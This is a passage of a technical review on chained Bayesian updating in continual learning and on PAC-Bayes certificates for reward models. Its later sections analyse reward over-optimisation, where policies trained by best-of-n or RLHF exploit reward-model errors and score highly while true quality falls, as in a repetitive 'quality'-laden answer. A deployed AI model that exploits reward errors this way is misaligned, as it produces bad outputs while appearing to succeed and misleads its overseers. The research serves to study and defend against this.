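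*Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) makes the required accuracy explicit for prediction. It compares a learner that uses approximate posteriors with one that uses exact Gibbs posteriors. The extra regret is governed by the sum over steps of

ε_t α_t + α_t²,

where ε_t is the width to which the exact posterior has narrowed and α_t is the distance of the approximation from it. Suppose that ε_t is 1/√t. Ignoring constants, an approximation that stays at a distance of 0.1 has a penalty of about 120 after 10,000 steps. If the distance is 0.1/√t instead, the penalty is about 1.1. A developer can therefore tolerate crude approximations early on but needs better ones later. Since α_t includes everything the chain has inherited, a small error at each update doesn't by itself satisfy the condition.

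Predictions can also remain good when the posterior is wrong. In *Variational Approximation of Factor Stochastic Volatility Models*, Gunawan, Kohn and Nott (2021) updated a variational posterior as new stock returns arrived. Their forecasts were very close to those of a much slower exact method, even though the variational posterior sometimes understated the variance. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) studies a chain that learns a function from pairwise comparisons, the kind of data used for reward models. Because the means and covariances no longer describe a Bayesian posterior after repeated approximation, the paper analyses the method as an ordinary algorithm for learning a fixed function. It shows that the chain still learns the function's essential structure, which supports the chain's estimates but not its stated uncertainty.

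### Revisiting earlier approximations

The methods so far leave old approximations unchanged, but a learner with access to old data can correct them. Thijssen and Wessels (2017), in *Approximating multivariate posterior distribution functions from Monte Carlo samples*, tested how much error there is to correct after a single update. They drew samples from the posterior for one dataset, fitted several kinds of smooth distribution to them, including Gaussian mixtures, and used each fit as the prior for a second dataset. These priors worked better than reweighting the original samples, but analysing both datasets together was still preferable.

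Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, derives the exact difference between chained variational updating and a variational approximation to all the data. After t tasks, the approximation Q_t represents each past loss ℓ_i by a simpler stand-in, ℓ̂_i. For a Gaussian Q_t, the stand-in is a quadratic function built from the slope and curvature of ℓ_i, averaged over Q_t. Khan shows that the best approximation to all t + 1 tasks is the member of the family that minimises

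average of ℓ_{t+1} under Q + KL(Q||Q_t) + Σ_i average of (ℓ_i − ℓ̂_i) under Q.  (15)

The first two terms are the usual chained update. The sum is the posterior correction, which measures how poorly the stand-ins approximate the past losses at the new distribution. The correction also includes a term for the original prior, which is zero if the prior belongs to the chosen family.

In the regression example, the stand-in for the first task keeps the curvature for each weight but omits the interaction between the weights. The correction is the average of this missing term, 10 × (θ_1 − 0.95) × (θ_2 − 0.95). Adding it moves the means from 1.45 and 0.95 to the exact values of 1.83 and 0.15. The variances remain too small because (15) gives the best distribution within the family rather than the exact posterior. With a full covariance matrix, the stand-in would equal the true loss, and no correction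 would be needed.

For other models, a more flexible approximation generally needs a smaller correction. Khan also shows that several existing methods, including EWC, amount to dropping or approximating the correction. For a linear model and Gaussians of fixed width, the correction penalises differences between the old and new models' predictions on old inputs, so the learner needs those inputs but not their labels. For a neural network, the correction has a further term that grows with the old model's mistakes and with how far the network departs from a linear approximation. Matching the old predictions would therefore preserve some of the old mistakes.

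The full correction needs every past loss, so the learner must keep all the old data. Replaying a sample of old examples gives an estimate that needs less data. The derivation also assumes that Q_t is already the best approximation to the first t tasks. If earlier updates omitted the correction or stopped training early, the stand-ins no longer multiply to give Q_t, and (15) doesn't fully correct the error accumulated over the updates.

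A corrected posterior may have a worse certificate. In the regression example, the corrected update has a divergence of 7.9 nats from the previous posterior, compared with 1.5 for the uncorrected one, because it must move the second weight as well as the first. The bound in inequality (5) increases with this divergence, even though the correction brings the chain closer to the exact posterior.

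## What happens when neural networks are updated this way?

A neural network updated on one task after another can get worse at an old task because the approximations are poor, or because no single posterior suits all the tasks. Training the same network on all the data at once can distinguish these causes. Exact updating gives the same posterior whether the network sees the data in sequence or all at once, so if joint training does well and sequential training does badly, the approximations are the problem. If both kinds of training do badly, better approximations won't help.

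### Variational continual learning

Later critics used variational continual learning (VCL), the chained variational method of Nguyen and colleagues, as their main test case. For neural networks, VCL approximates each posterior with a Gaussian that has a separate mean and width for every weight.

Nguyen and colleagues expected errors to accumulate, so they also tested VCL with a coreset, a small set of examples stored from each task and left out of the chained updates. Before making predictions, the learner updates a copy of the current posterior on the coreset, but it carries only the original forward, so no example counts twice. Randomly chosen coreset examples could therefore serve as a held-out test of the chained posterior, as in inequality (10), but not of the copy that makes the predictions, because the copy has trained on them.

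The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on all tasks after training on the last one. Synaptic intelligence (SI) resembles EWC but estimates each weight's importance differently. The Laplace column is for a chained Laplace approximation with a separate width for each weight.

| Benchmark | VCL | VCL with coreset | EWC | SI | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | 90 | 93 | 84 | 86 | 82 |
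| Split MNIST, 5 tasks | 97.0 | 98.4 | 63.1 | 98.9 | 61.2 |
| Split notMNIST, 5 tasks | 92.0 | 96 | 71 | 94 | 63 |

The coresets held 200 images per task for permuted MNIST and 40 for split MNIST. With 5,000 images per task, accuracy on permuted MNIST rose to 95.5%. On these figures, VCL retains most of what it learns, and the stored examples add only a few percentage points of accuracy. But in both split benchmarks, each task had its own output layer, or head, and the network was given the correct head during testing. It only had to choose between two classes, so guessing would have scored 50%.

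### Stricter tests

Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argued that such benchmarks flatter methods that carry only a prior forward. They proposed five conditions for a realistic test:

- inputs from later tasks resemble those from earlier ones,
- all tasks share the same outputs,
- the test doesn't reveal which task an input belongs to,
- the learner can't freely retrain on old tasks,
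- there are more than two tasks.

Permuted MNIST fails the first condition. Images with newly shuffled pixels don't resemble anything the network has seen, so its predictions are uncertain at the start of each task, whereas in most applications they would be confident and wrong. Using a separate output head for each task violates the second and third conditions. If a network has learned the digits 0 to 7 and is then shown a 1, separate heads limit its choice to 0 or 1. With a shared output layer, it may predict 7, which it learned more recently.

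Split MNIST with a shared output layer meets all five conditions. In this test, VCL without a coreset and EWC both classified only the most recent task correctly, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 20% after five tasks. Such a network could still have a good certificate under inequality (5), because the inequality covers each posterior only on its own task.

Farquhar and Gal then kept the training the same but, during testing, blocked all outputs except the two for the correct task. Every method now succeeded. The networks could still tell a 0 from a 1 but could no longer tell either from the digits in later tasks. One possible reason is the loss of correlations between weights, as in the earlier regression example.

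Farquhar and Gal (2019), in *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning*, measured how much the chained prior contributes when the learner also has stored examples. They compared coreset VCL to a version that resets to the original prior before every task. Both versions train on all of the current task's data and then on the coreset. Nguyen and colleagues had found that coresets do poorly alone, but they trained that baseline only on the stored examples, not on the rest of the current task's data.

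On split MNIST with a shared output layer, the versions with and without the chained prior performed equally well. The results were averages over ten runs with standard errors of about a tenth of a point, so even a one-point contribution from the chained prior would probably have been visible. On permuted MNIST, removing the chained prior did lower accuracy.

Another method, variational generative replay (VGR), trains a generator on each task's images and later uses its output, 6,000 images per digit, in place of the old data. It starts from the original prior each time. VGR used the same kind of network and variational approximation as VCL, yet its accuracy on the shared-output test was nearly perfect. A Gaussian with separate widths can therefore represent a good classifier for all ten digits. The failure occurs when a Gaussian fitted to the early digits is the learner's only record of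 them.

VGR is slower than VCL and depends on generators that can imitate the old data, which is probably easier for digits than for most other inputs. But it produces more useful uncertainty estimates. Farquhar and Gal measured how much the networks drawn from each posterior disagreed about an image's label. This disagreement should be low for digits the learner has seen and high for the rest. VGR's posteriors showed this pattern, but VCL's did not after the first task.

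### Sampling the posterior

If a Gaussian with separate widths is a poor record of old tasks, a more accurate posterior might preserve them better. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues tested this in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses the gradient of the log-posterior to sample the network's weights. Given enough time, its samples follow the exact posterior. HMC is far too slow for most networks, but researchers treat it as the gold standard for small ones.

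HMC produces a list of sampled weight settings, but the next update needs a prior density that it can evaluate and differentiate at any point. After each task, Kessler and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and used it as the next prior. They chose the number of components by how well the mixture fitted held-out samples. They also tried normalising flows, which are more flexible, but found them too unstable.

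The data were points in a plane, divided into five tasks. Each task was to separate circles from squares in one region, with the regions running from left to right. The network had two layers and a hidden size of 10, so it had fewer than 200 weights. All five tasks used the same output.

The chain of posteriors lost accuracy on earlier tasks and did hardly better than VCL with a shared output, while VCL with separate heads did clearly better than both. A second set of toy tasks gave similar results. Yet inference within each task seemed close to exact. Kessler and colleagues ran 20 HMC chains of 10,000 steps after a warm-up, and standard diagnostics indicated that these had converged. Networks drawn from the fitted mixture were also as accurate on the current task as the HMC samples.

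HMC on the data from all five tasks at once reached a test accuracy of 100%. With an exact density for the old posterior, the chain's last update would have had the same target distribution as this joint run. The main difference is that the joint run used the earlier tasks' data directly, while the chain used a mixture fitted to samples. The mixture, including any fault it inherited from the samples, therefore explains essentially all of the forgetting, so the result is not evidence that exact Bayesian updating forgets. Kessler and colleagues also name density estimation as the source of error, because the mixture removes probability from regions needed for the new task.

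Measuring accuracy on the current task can't reveal this problem, since it tests only networks that are likely under the mixture. The next task may need networks that are rare under the old posterior, and the 20 chains give at most 200,000 samples, which could easily include none of them. Where there are no samples, the mixture's density depends on how quickly its components fall off rather than on data.

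A richer posterior may add little unless it is accurate in the regions that later tasks favour, and the learner doesn't know those regions in advance. The mixture of several Gaussians wasn't accurate enough even for a network with fewer than 200 weights.

### When exact updating also does badly

Kessler and colleagues next removed the approximation by using a model with one unknown mean, a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, so that every update is exact. The first task has 110 observations centred on −1, and the second has 110 centred on 1. After both tasks, the posterior mean is near 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the posterior standard deviation is only about 0.07, so the posterior is tightly concentrated around a value that is wrong for both tasks.

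The problem here is that the model is misspecified, since it assumes one mean where there are two. Chaining the updates doesn't cause this, because a single update on all 220 observations gives the same posterior. Kessler and colleagues suggest a mixture model instead. They also point out that a developer can't confirm that a model suits every task without having data from all of them beforehand, which continual learning rarely allows.

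Unequal task sizes make the conflict worse for the smaller task. The table ignores the prior, whose influence is small after 220 observations.

| Observations in task 1 and task 2 | Final mean | Squared distance from task 1's centre | Squared distance from task 2's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 and 200 | 0.82 | 3.31 | 0.03 |

Bayes' rule gives each observation equal weight, so a task with ten times the data has ten times the influence. If the developer cares equally about both tasks, they can multiply the old posterior's precision by ten before the second update. The final mean is then 0 again, but this only splits the error equally between the tasks. If both tasks had the same centre, no difference in dataset size would cause forgetting.

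Kessler and colleagues extend the argument about task sizes to neural networks. They approximate the loss by a quadratic function with constant curvature, replace the network with a linear approximation, and assume that the best value of each weight drifts randomly while being pulled towards zero. Each weight's update then has the same form as in the one-dimensional model, and a large new task can outweigh the prior.

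This is weaker evidence than the example with one mean. The assumed drift causes forgetting by itself, because it makes old observations count for less. In the earlier one-dimensional chain with drift, older data keep only about 0.2% of their influence after twenty exact updates, whatever the size of the first task. The linear approximation also leaves out the main advantage of a large network, which is that it may have weight settings that fit both tasks well. If it does, a larger second task need not harm performance on the first.

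In these examples, a perfect chain does only as well as the joint posterior, so better approximation can't improve results beyond that. A similar limit applies to Khan's posterior correction. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) makes the related point that VCL and EWC both update one shared set of parameters, so they can succeed only if some setting of those parameters is an acceptable compromise between the tasks.

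### Changing the model instead

Kessler and colleagues conclude that researchers should model how the tasks arise instead of chaining posteriors over a network's weights. Their method, ProtoCL, uses an ordinary network to turn each image into a vector. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over each class's average vector, which it can update exactly, and a count-based distribution over how common the classes are. It also stores 200 examples per task so that the network still maps old classes to distinct vectors after further training.

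The next table gives average accuracy in percent over ten runs, with a shared output layer and no task labels at test time. Function-space variational inference constrains the network's predictions instead of its individual weights.

| Method | Stored examples | Split MNIST | Split Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | None | 33.0 | 32.8 |
| VCL | 200 per task | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Function-space variational inference | 200 per task | 92.9 | 80.6 |
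| ProtoCL | 200 per task | 93.7 | 82.7 |

VCL reaches 33.0% accuracy on split MNIST here, compared with 97.0% in Nguyen and colleagues' version with separate heads. The networks differ slightly in size, but most of the drop probably comes from the change in the test. The gain from adding a coreset to VCL is uncertain because the standard errors are 17 to 19 points.

ProtoCL's lead over function-space variational inference is also within the margin of error on both datasets, but it trains much faster, taking about six minutes instead of twelve hours on a split version of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy there was 55.8%, but only 24.0% on ten tasks from CIFAR-100. All the best results in the table use stored examples, and the comparison doesn't show how much of ProtoCL's accuracy comes from its exact updates rather than from the 200 examples per task.

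### Larger networks and low-rank adapters

Developers often update large models by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, called an adapter, made from two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. A posterior over the adapter is therefore easier to store, but its full covariance matrix would still have about 17 billion entries.

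*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) presents LaLoRA, a method that uses a Laplace approximation to penalise changes to the adapter that would harm earlier abilities. When a pretrained model was fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning, a version with a separate width for each parameter reduced forgetting while the model still learned the new task well. Because this was a single update, it is evidence that an approximate posterior can protect earlier abilities once, but it doesn't test whether the protection lasts when each approximation builds on the one before.

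Adapters can also reduce forgetting without a posterior. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses a two-task model in which low-rank updates can interfere less with features from the first task. Raising the rank improves transfer only until it reaches the number of dimensions the new task needs, but forgetting keeps growing past that point. Freezing the hidden units that matter most for the first task reduces forgetting further. The same patterns appeared in a shallow network on MNIST and in the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

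An experiment on chained adapter posteriors would therefore have to hold the rank fixed and compare the chain with both joint training and an adapter with no posterior penalty. It would also need more than two tasks, because in Farquhar and Gal's shared-output test, VCL with a coreset looked as good as VGR after two tasks and fell behind only later.

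## What would a bound say about a reward model that is updated repeatedly?

A reward model tested on human comparisons is a predictor with a bounded loss, so the bounds for chained updating apply to it. They give an upper limit on how often the model disagrees with the people who label the comparisons. Developers then use the model to select outputs with high scores or to train another model to produce them. This changes which outputs the reward model has to judge, and the bounds don't account for that change.

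### Building the certificate

In each comparison, a person sees a prompt x with two outputs, a and b, and picks the better one. A reward model r gives each output a score. The usual way to turn scores into a prediction is the Bradley–Terry model, which Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, write as

probability that people prefer a to b = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

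A score difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 to 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to people's actual choices. This loss is unbounded, so the certificate needs a bounded substitute. The simplest is the misordering loss, which is 1 if the preferred output fails to get the higher score and 0 otherwise. Another is a clipped Bradley–Terry loss. If people preferred a to b, it is

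min{ K, log(1 + exp(r(x, b) − r(x, a))) } / K,  (16)

where K is a cap fixed in advance.

The developer then repeats four steps in each round t:

1. Take last round's approximate posterior Q_{t−1}, such as a Gaussian over the model's weights, as the prior.
2. Collect m new comparisons.
3. Train a new approximate posterior Q_t by any method.
4. Record the average loss of Q_t on the new comparisons, and the divergence KL(Q_t||Q_{t−1}).

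After the last round, the developer puts these figures into inequality (5) to bound the average expected loss. Suppose there are 20 rounds of 5,000 comparisons, each update has a divergence of 50 nats, λ = 1,400 and δ = 0.05. The penalty is then 0.07, so an average training error of 0.25 gives a bound of 0.32. With probability at least 95% over the comparisons, reward models drawn from the 20 posteriors misorder at most 32% of new pairs on average, provided that each posterior is tested on pairs sampled and labelled as in its own round. The bound is useful only if the divergence stays small. At 5,000 nats per update, the penalty would be at least 0.71.

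Part of the 32% may come from label noise. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong regardless of the pair, a model that misorders a fraction e of pairs disagrees with a fraction 0.2 + 0.6e of labels. A certificate of 0.32 then means that e is at most 0.2. This correction works only for random mistakes. If labellers consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, a model that learns the same preference gets a low loss.

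The clipped loss keeps some information about the size of score differences, but its penalty is larger. With K = 4, the penalty in the original units is 4 × 0.07 = 0.28, so a training loss of 0.50 would give a bound of 0.78. A model that gives every output the same score has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so the bound would not guarantee that the trained model does better than that.

### How the conditions compare with practice

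Inequality (5) tolerates some common departures from independent sampling, though often at the cost of a weaker conclusion.

| Practice | Is (5) still valid? | What it then covers |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers' standards change between rounds | Yes | Each round's own standards |
| Earlier results determine which pairs people compare | Yes, with a redefined expected loss | Pairs chosen in the same way |
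| Many comparisons share a prompt | Yes, if each prompt counts as one observation | New prompts |
| The developer reuses old comparisons | Yes, if the training loss in (5) excludes them | New comparisons |
| The developer deploys one fixed model | No, without a different bound | Random draws from the posterior |

If a developer asks people to compare the pairs for which the model's predictions are least certain, and revises the choice after every label, the comparisons within a round are no longer independent. The proof still works if we replace er_t with the average, over the m comparisons, of each one's expected loss given everything that came before it. Each comparison contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²/(8m²)), so the product of the m factors is at most exp(λ²/(8m)), as before.

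However, if an algorithm picks each pair deterministically, only the label is random, so the bound covers new labels for the pairs already chosen. To get a bound for ordinary pairs, the developer could choose 1,000 of the 5,000 at random and compute the training loss in (5) from those alone. The model can still train on all 5,000, but the penalty rises to about 0.16.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes experiments with 300 comparisons per prompt, so its largest training set, of 300,000 comparisons, has only 1,000 prompts. A reward model that does well on one pair for a prompt will probably do well on the others, so their losses are not independent. It is safer to average the 300 losses for each prompt and treat the average as one observation. With a divergence of 50, the penalty is then about 0.16, compared with 0.009 if all 300,000 comparisons were independent.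 The same reasoning applies when several people label the same pair.

Labellers' preferences may drift, for example towards short answers, and the average over all rounds could hide the resulting errors in the latest one. With 5,000 comparisons per round, a separate certificate for the last round has a penalty of 0.073, only slightly more than the 0.07 for the average, so the developer loses little by reporting both.

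The reward model can train on old comparisons again, but they don't count as new evidence in the certificate, just as replayed e-mails don't in the spam filter example.

### Certificates for a single deployed model

Developers usually deploy one reward model instead of drawing a new one for each comparison. One way to cover this case is to use Haddouche and Guedj's bounds for a single random draw. Another is to make the trained model so simple to describe that even a single model has a small divergence from the prior. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) does this for language models that judge whether a response is safe.

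The method starts from an existing safety judge, freezes it and trains a very small adapter. The adapter's parameters are then rounded to a few bits and compressed. The prior halves an adapter's probability for every extra bit in its description, so the divergence for one adapter is roughly its length in bits times log 2. In the smallest version for a model with 32 layers, each layer has one 2-bit number and all layers share a 16-bit scale, which makes 80 bits in total. Encoding the length of the description brings this to at most 91 bits, or 63 nats.

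Lamb and colleagues tested five judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 labelled prompt–response pairs, the certificates for the error rate lay between 0.169 and 0.226. The penalty for an 80-bit adapter is only about 0.01 at this sample size, so the judge's own errors make up most of the certificate. Standard LoRA adapters had test errors 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower, but they took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe, and all their bounds were vacuous.

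The same idea could work over repeated updates. The developer would treat last round's model as the frozen base, and only the description of the update would count toward the penalty. At 63 nats per round and 5,000 comparisons, the penalty would be about 0.08, and the certificate would apply to the deployed model itself. This approach violates Haddouche and Guedj's condition on sets with zero probability, but the proof that multiplies the steps together doesn't use that condition. Lamb and colleagues adapted each judge only once, so we don't know whether a long series of small updates could keep a reward model accurate.

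No preprint seems to report a PAC-Bayes certificate computed for a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons. The closest result is a theorem in *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Its reward model first infers hidden variables, such as how much safety matters for a prompt and how coherent a response is, and then computes the score from them. The theorem bounds how often the model misorders a pair of responses, but the experiments report accuracy and give no value for the bound.

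Its penalty also adds up a divergence for every training comparison, so it doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate. If the hidden variables for each comparison have a total divergence of 1 nat, the penalty is about 0.71 however large the dataset is. A penalty of 0.1 requires at most 0.02 nats per comparison.

Another problem is that the divergence covers the hidden variables but not the weights of the networks that infer them. Suppose a network has memorised 64,000 training pairs, and it returns the prior for those pairs but reverses the order of all others. The training error is 0.5, the divergence is zero and the stated bound is about 0.52, but the network misorders almost every new pair. The example is contrived, but it shows that the theorem needs another term or a restriction on how the networks learn.

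### What optimisation against the model can do

Lamb and colleagues' guarantee requires the generator to stay fixed, including its weights, system prompt and sampling method. But developers train a reward model to change the generator or choose among its outputs. A reward model that is accurate on the original outputs can be much less accurate on the ones that optimisation favours.

The reference policy is the original generator. Suppose 5% of its outputs are bad, and the reward model's only mistake is to score them above all the others. It misorders a pair only when exactly one of the two outputs is bad, which happens with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Even a certificate of 0.10, much better than the one in the example above, would not rule out this reward model.

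In best-of-n sampling, the developer generates n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 16, selection can make any output at most 16 times as likely, so the selected output is bad with probability at most 16 × 0.05 = 0.80. The exact worst case is lower, at 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56, because the selected output can be bad only if at least one of the 16 is. The reward model in this example reaches that value because it picks a bad output whenever there is one.

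Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the generator itself to produce outputs with high scores, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the reference policy. Let q be the probability of a bad output after training. Sorting outputs into bad and good can't increase the divergence between two policies, so if the new policy is within 2 nats of the reference,

q log(q/0.05) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.95) ≤ 2.

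The largest q that satisfies this is about 0.82. A policy reaches it by making every bad output 16.4 times as likely and every good output about a fifth as likely. With a KL penalty of strength β, ideal RLHF multiplies each output's probability by exp(score/β) and rescales, so a score advantage of about 4.5β for the bad outputs is enough to produce this shift.

The next table compares the two methods. The divergence of best-of-n sampling comes from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Yang and colleagues use this formula but note that later work showed it is only an upper bound.

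| Outputs per prompt | Divergence from reference (nats) | Worst case for best-of-n | Worst case for any policy at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

These are worst cases because they assume that the reward model's mistakes all favour bad outputs and outweigh every real difference in quality. If the model underrated the outputs it misjudged, selection would make them rarer. The certificate can be the same in both situations, because the misordering loss counts mistakes regardless of which outputs they favour or by how much.

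*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) includes this effect in a bound for RLHF. For scores between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's average reward is at most the reward model's root mean squared error on its training distribution, multiplied by a coverage coefficient. The coefficient equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as the policy moves away from it. If the bad outputs should score 0 but score 1, the root mean squared error is √0.05 = 0.22. For the policy that produces them 82% of the time, the coefficient is 3.7. The product is 0.82, which is also the actual error in the average reward.

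This theorem would be hard to turn into a number for a real system. As Tang and colleagues point out, developers can't usually observe the squared error from pairwise labels, and a bound on misordered pairs doesn't supply it. The coefficient can also become very large for long texts. Suppose a policy changes the probabilities of each token, or piece of a word, so slightly that the squared probability ratio averages 1.01 under the reference policy. After 500 tokens, the total divergence is only about 2.5 nats, but the coefficient is 12. With a root-mean-square error of 0.22, the bound is 2.7, even though rewards can't exceed 1.

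Tang and colleagues also give a PAC-Bayes version, which uses the divergence between distributions over policies to bound overfitting to the evaluation prompts. More prompts reduce that part of the bound but leave the reward-model error unchanged. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) derives a gap that shrinks as 1/√n with n samples, but assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the data cover them well. The paper warns that ignoring misspecification could lead developers to underestimate alignment errors.

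The difficulty comes from using a learned reward. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) study tasks where a program can check each output, such as mathematics and coding. Their PAC-Bayes bounds on the accuracy of the trained policy's own outputs are within 6–11% of its measured accuracy. The policy can move far from the reference without invalidating the bounds, because the checker scores whatever the policy produces.

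### Testing the model on optimised outputs

Before updating the reward model, the developer can check the effect of optimisation by testing the old model on new comparisons that include outputs from the optimised policy. With 5,000 comparisons, this held-out test has a penalty of only 0.017. It is more informative than the previous round's certificate, which covers only outputs from before the optimisation.

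The share of pairs that the old reward model misorders depends heavily on where the two outputs in each pair come from, as the table shows for the example above.

| Selection | Both from reference policy | Both from optimised policy | One from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 0.095 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Best of 64 | 0.095 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

With best-of-64 sampling, the reward model looks better than before if optimised outputs are compared only with each other, because nearly all of them are bad and the model can still rank bad outputs correctly against each other. Comparing them with reference outputs immediately reveals the problem. Inequality (5) holds whichever comparison is used, so a developer who compares only the latest outputs could unknowingly obtain a reassuring certificate.

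Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, discusses the general version of this loop, in which a system produces the data and the evaluator for its own later training. He stresses that breaking a theorem's assumptions removes the guarantee but doesn't show that the system will fail. The loop doesn't break the assumptions of (5), which allow each round's distribution to depend on the past. But the bound only covers the round just finished, and optimising against the new reward model changes the distribution again. Sengupta cites a 2020 result by Perdomo and colleagues that repeated retraining converges if the data depend weakly enough on the model. The result also requires a smooth and strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

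### Measured over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the real quality of the outputs falls. In the standard experiment, from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2023 work, a large "gold" reward model labels comparisons in place of people, and a smaller "proxy" model learns from those labels. The researchers then optimise outputs against the proxy and evaluate them with the gold model. In Sengupta's summary, the gap between the two scores grew with the square root of the KL divergence, so quadrupling the divergence would double the gap.

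Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect with a proxy of 70 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. During reinforcement learning, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward began to collapse after a few thousand steps. One of the resulting answers kept repeating words such as "quality" and "integrity", and it scored 7.1 under the proxy and −0.9 under the gold model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 outputs per prompt, a divergence of about 8.4 nats, the gold reward rose and then began to fall.

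The more recent *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses larger models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M = 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A formula based on √(log M) fitted the results well across model sizes, levels of label noise and optimisation methods. Over this range of M, √(log M) grows by only 40%, so adding comparisons may improve results slowly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimisation persists across RLHF, direct training on preferences and best-of-n selection. It also describes theoretical work which found that an initial improvement followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods.

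These experiments show that optimisation can turn small errors in a reward model into large ones, though less suddenly than in the worst-case calculation. The experiments may understate the problem because the gold model is itself a reward model. If the gold and proxy models both overrate the same kind of output, producing more of it will look like an improvement.

Better accuracy on comparisons doesn't guarantee improvement on every measure either. Liu and colleagues raised their reward model's accuracy on one test set from 89.0% to 92.4%. An 8-billion-parameter language model trained against it improved from 60.4% to 84.0% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where another language model picks the better of two answers. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, its win rate rose from 44.8% to 48.1%, but its length-corrected win rate fell from 55.3% to 52.0%. Longer answers may account for some of the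 gain.

### Penalising uncertain scores

A Bayesian reward model could limit over-optimisation by lowering the scores of outputs whose scores are uncertain. Yang and colleagues fitted a Laplace approximation to the weights of a LoRA adapter, which gives each output a mean score and a variance. They then subtracted k times either the standard deviation or the variance from the mean. In best-of-n sampling, both penalties reduced over-optimisation by similar amounts, though the variance penalty may have worked slightly better at low divergences.

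Averaging an ensemble of reward models also did much better than a single model. However, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that optimisation can exploit all the members of an ensemble at once. The same could happen with a posterior. If no comparison in the training data penalised repetition, every reward model drawn from the posterior may score repetitive text highly, and the estimated uncertainty would then be low.

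*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) extends the approach with a variational model that infers a posterior over rewards from a few demonstrations in its prompt. It also describes a 2025 method by Lou and colleagues that separates label noise from uncertainty about the model. Both methods depend on uncertainty estimates that are roughly accurate for the outputs that optimisation favours.

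Chained updating can make this uncertainty much too small. In the earlier one-dimensional example, shrinking the variance by 10% at each of 50 updates left the standard deviation 6.5 times too small. The table shows how this affects a choice between two outputs when the penalty is one standard deviation.

| Output | Mean score | Correct standard deviation | Penalised score | Penalised score if the standard deviation is 6.5 times too small |
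|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Unfamiliar | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The developer selects the familiar output with the correct uncertainty but the unfamiliar one with the chain's uncertainty, which makes the penalty almost negligible. A penalty based on the variance would be even less accurate, at about 42 times too small.

The PAC-Bayes certificate would barely reflect this. For 1,000 independent Gaussian parameters, making every variance 10% too small produces a step error of 2.7 nats, which adds only 0.002 to the certificate when λ = 1,400. The narrower posterior may even have a better certificate, since reward models near its centre often make fewer mistakes than widely scattered ones. If unfamiliar outputs almost never appear in the comparisons, the model's uncertainty about them has almost no effect on the average loss.

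*PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes lower bound on the true value of a policy. It assumes that the true reward is never less than the observed reward R minus a known uncertainty penalty U. If U came from a chained posterior that was too narrow, this assumption could fail and the lower bound could be too high.

A developer can partly check the uncertainty with a loss that depends on the predicted probabilities, such as the Brier loss, which Lamb and colleagues also certify. The Brier loss is the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Suppose a reward model is right about 70% of pairs. Its Brier loss is 0.21 if it gives each prediction a probability of 70%, but 0.27 if an overly narrow posterior leads it to give 95%. A test on 5,000 fresh comparisons can detect this difference of 0.06, because the test's penalty is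 only 0.017. The comparisons must include outputs from the optimised policy, since a model can be well calibrated on familiar outputs and overconfident on the ones that get the highest scores.

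## Do these bounds support claims of provable safety?

A certificate for a reward model limits how often the model disagrees with people's labels. To call the resulting system provably safe, a developer must also argue from the labels to the trained policy's behaviour and its effects. Safety-critical industries set out such arguments in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. For a reward model, the argument involves four claims.

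| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The reward model predicts labels well on average | Fresh comparisons and a certificate that matches the theorem |
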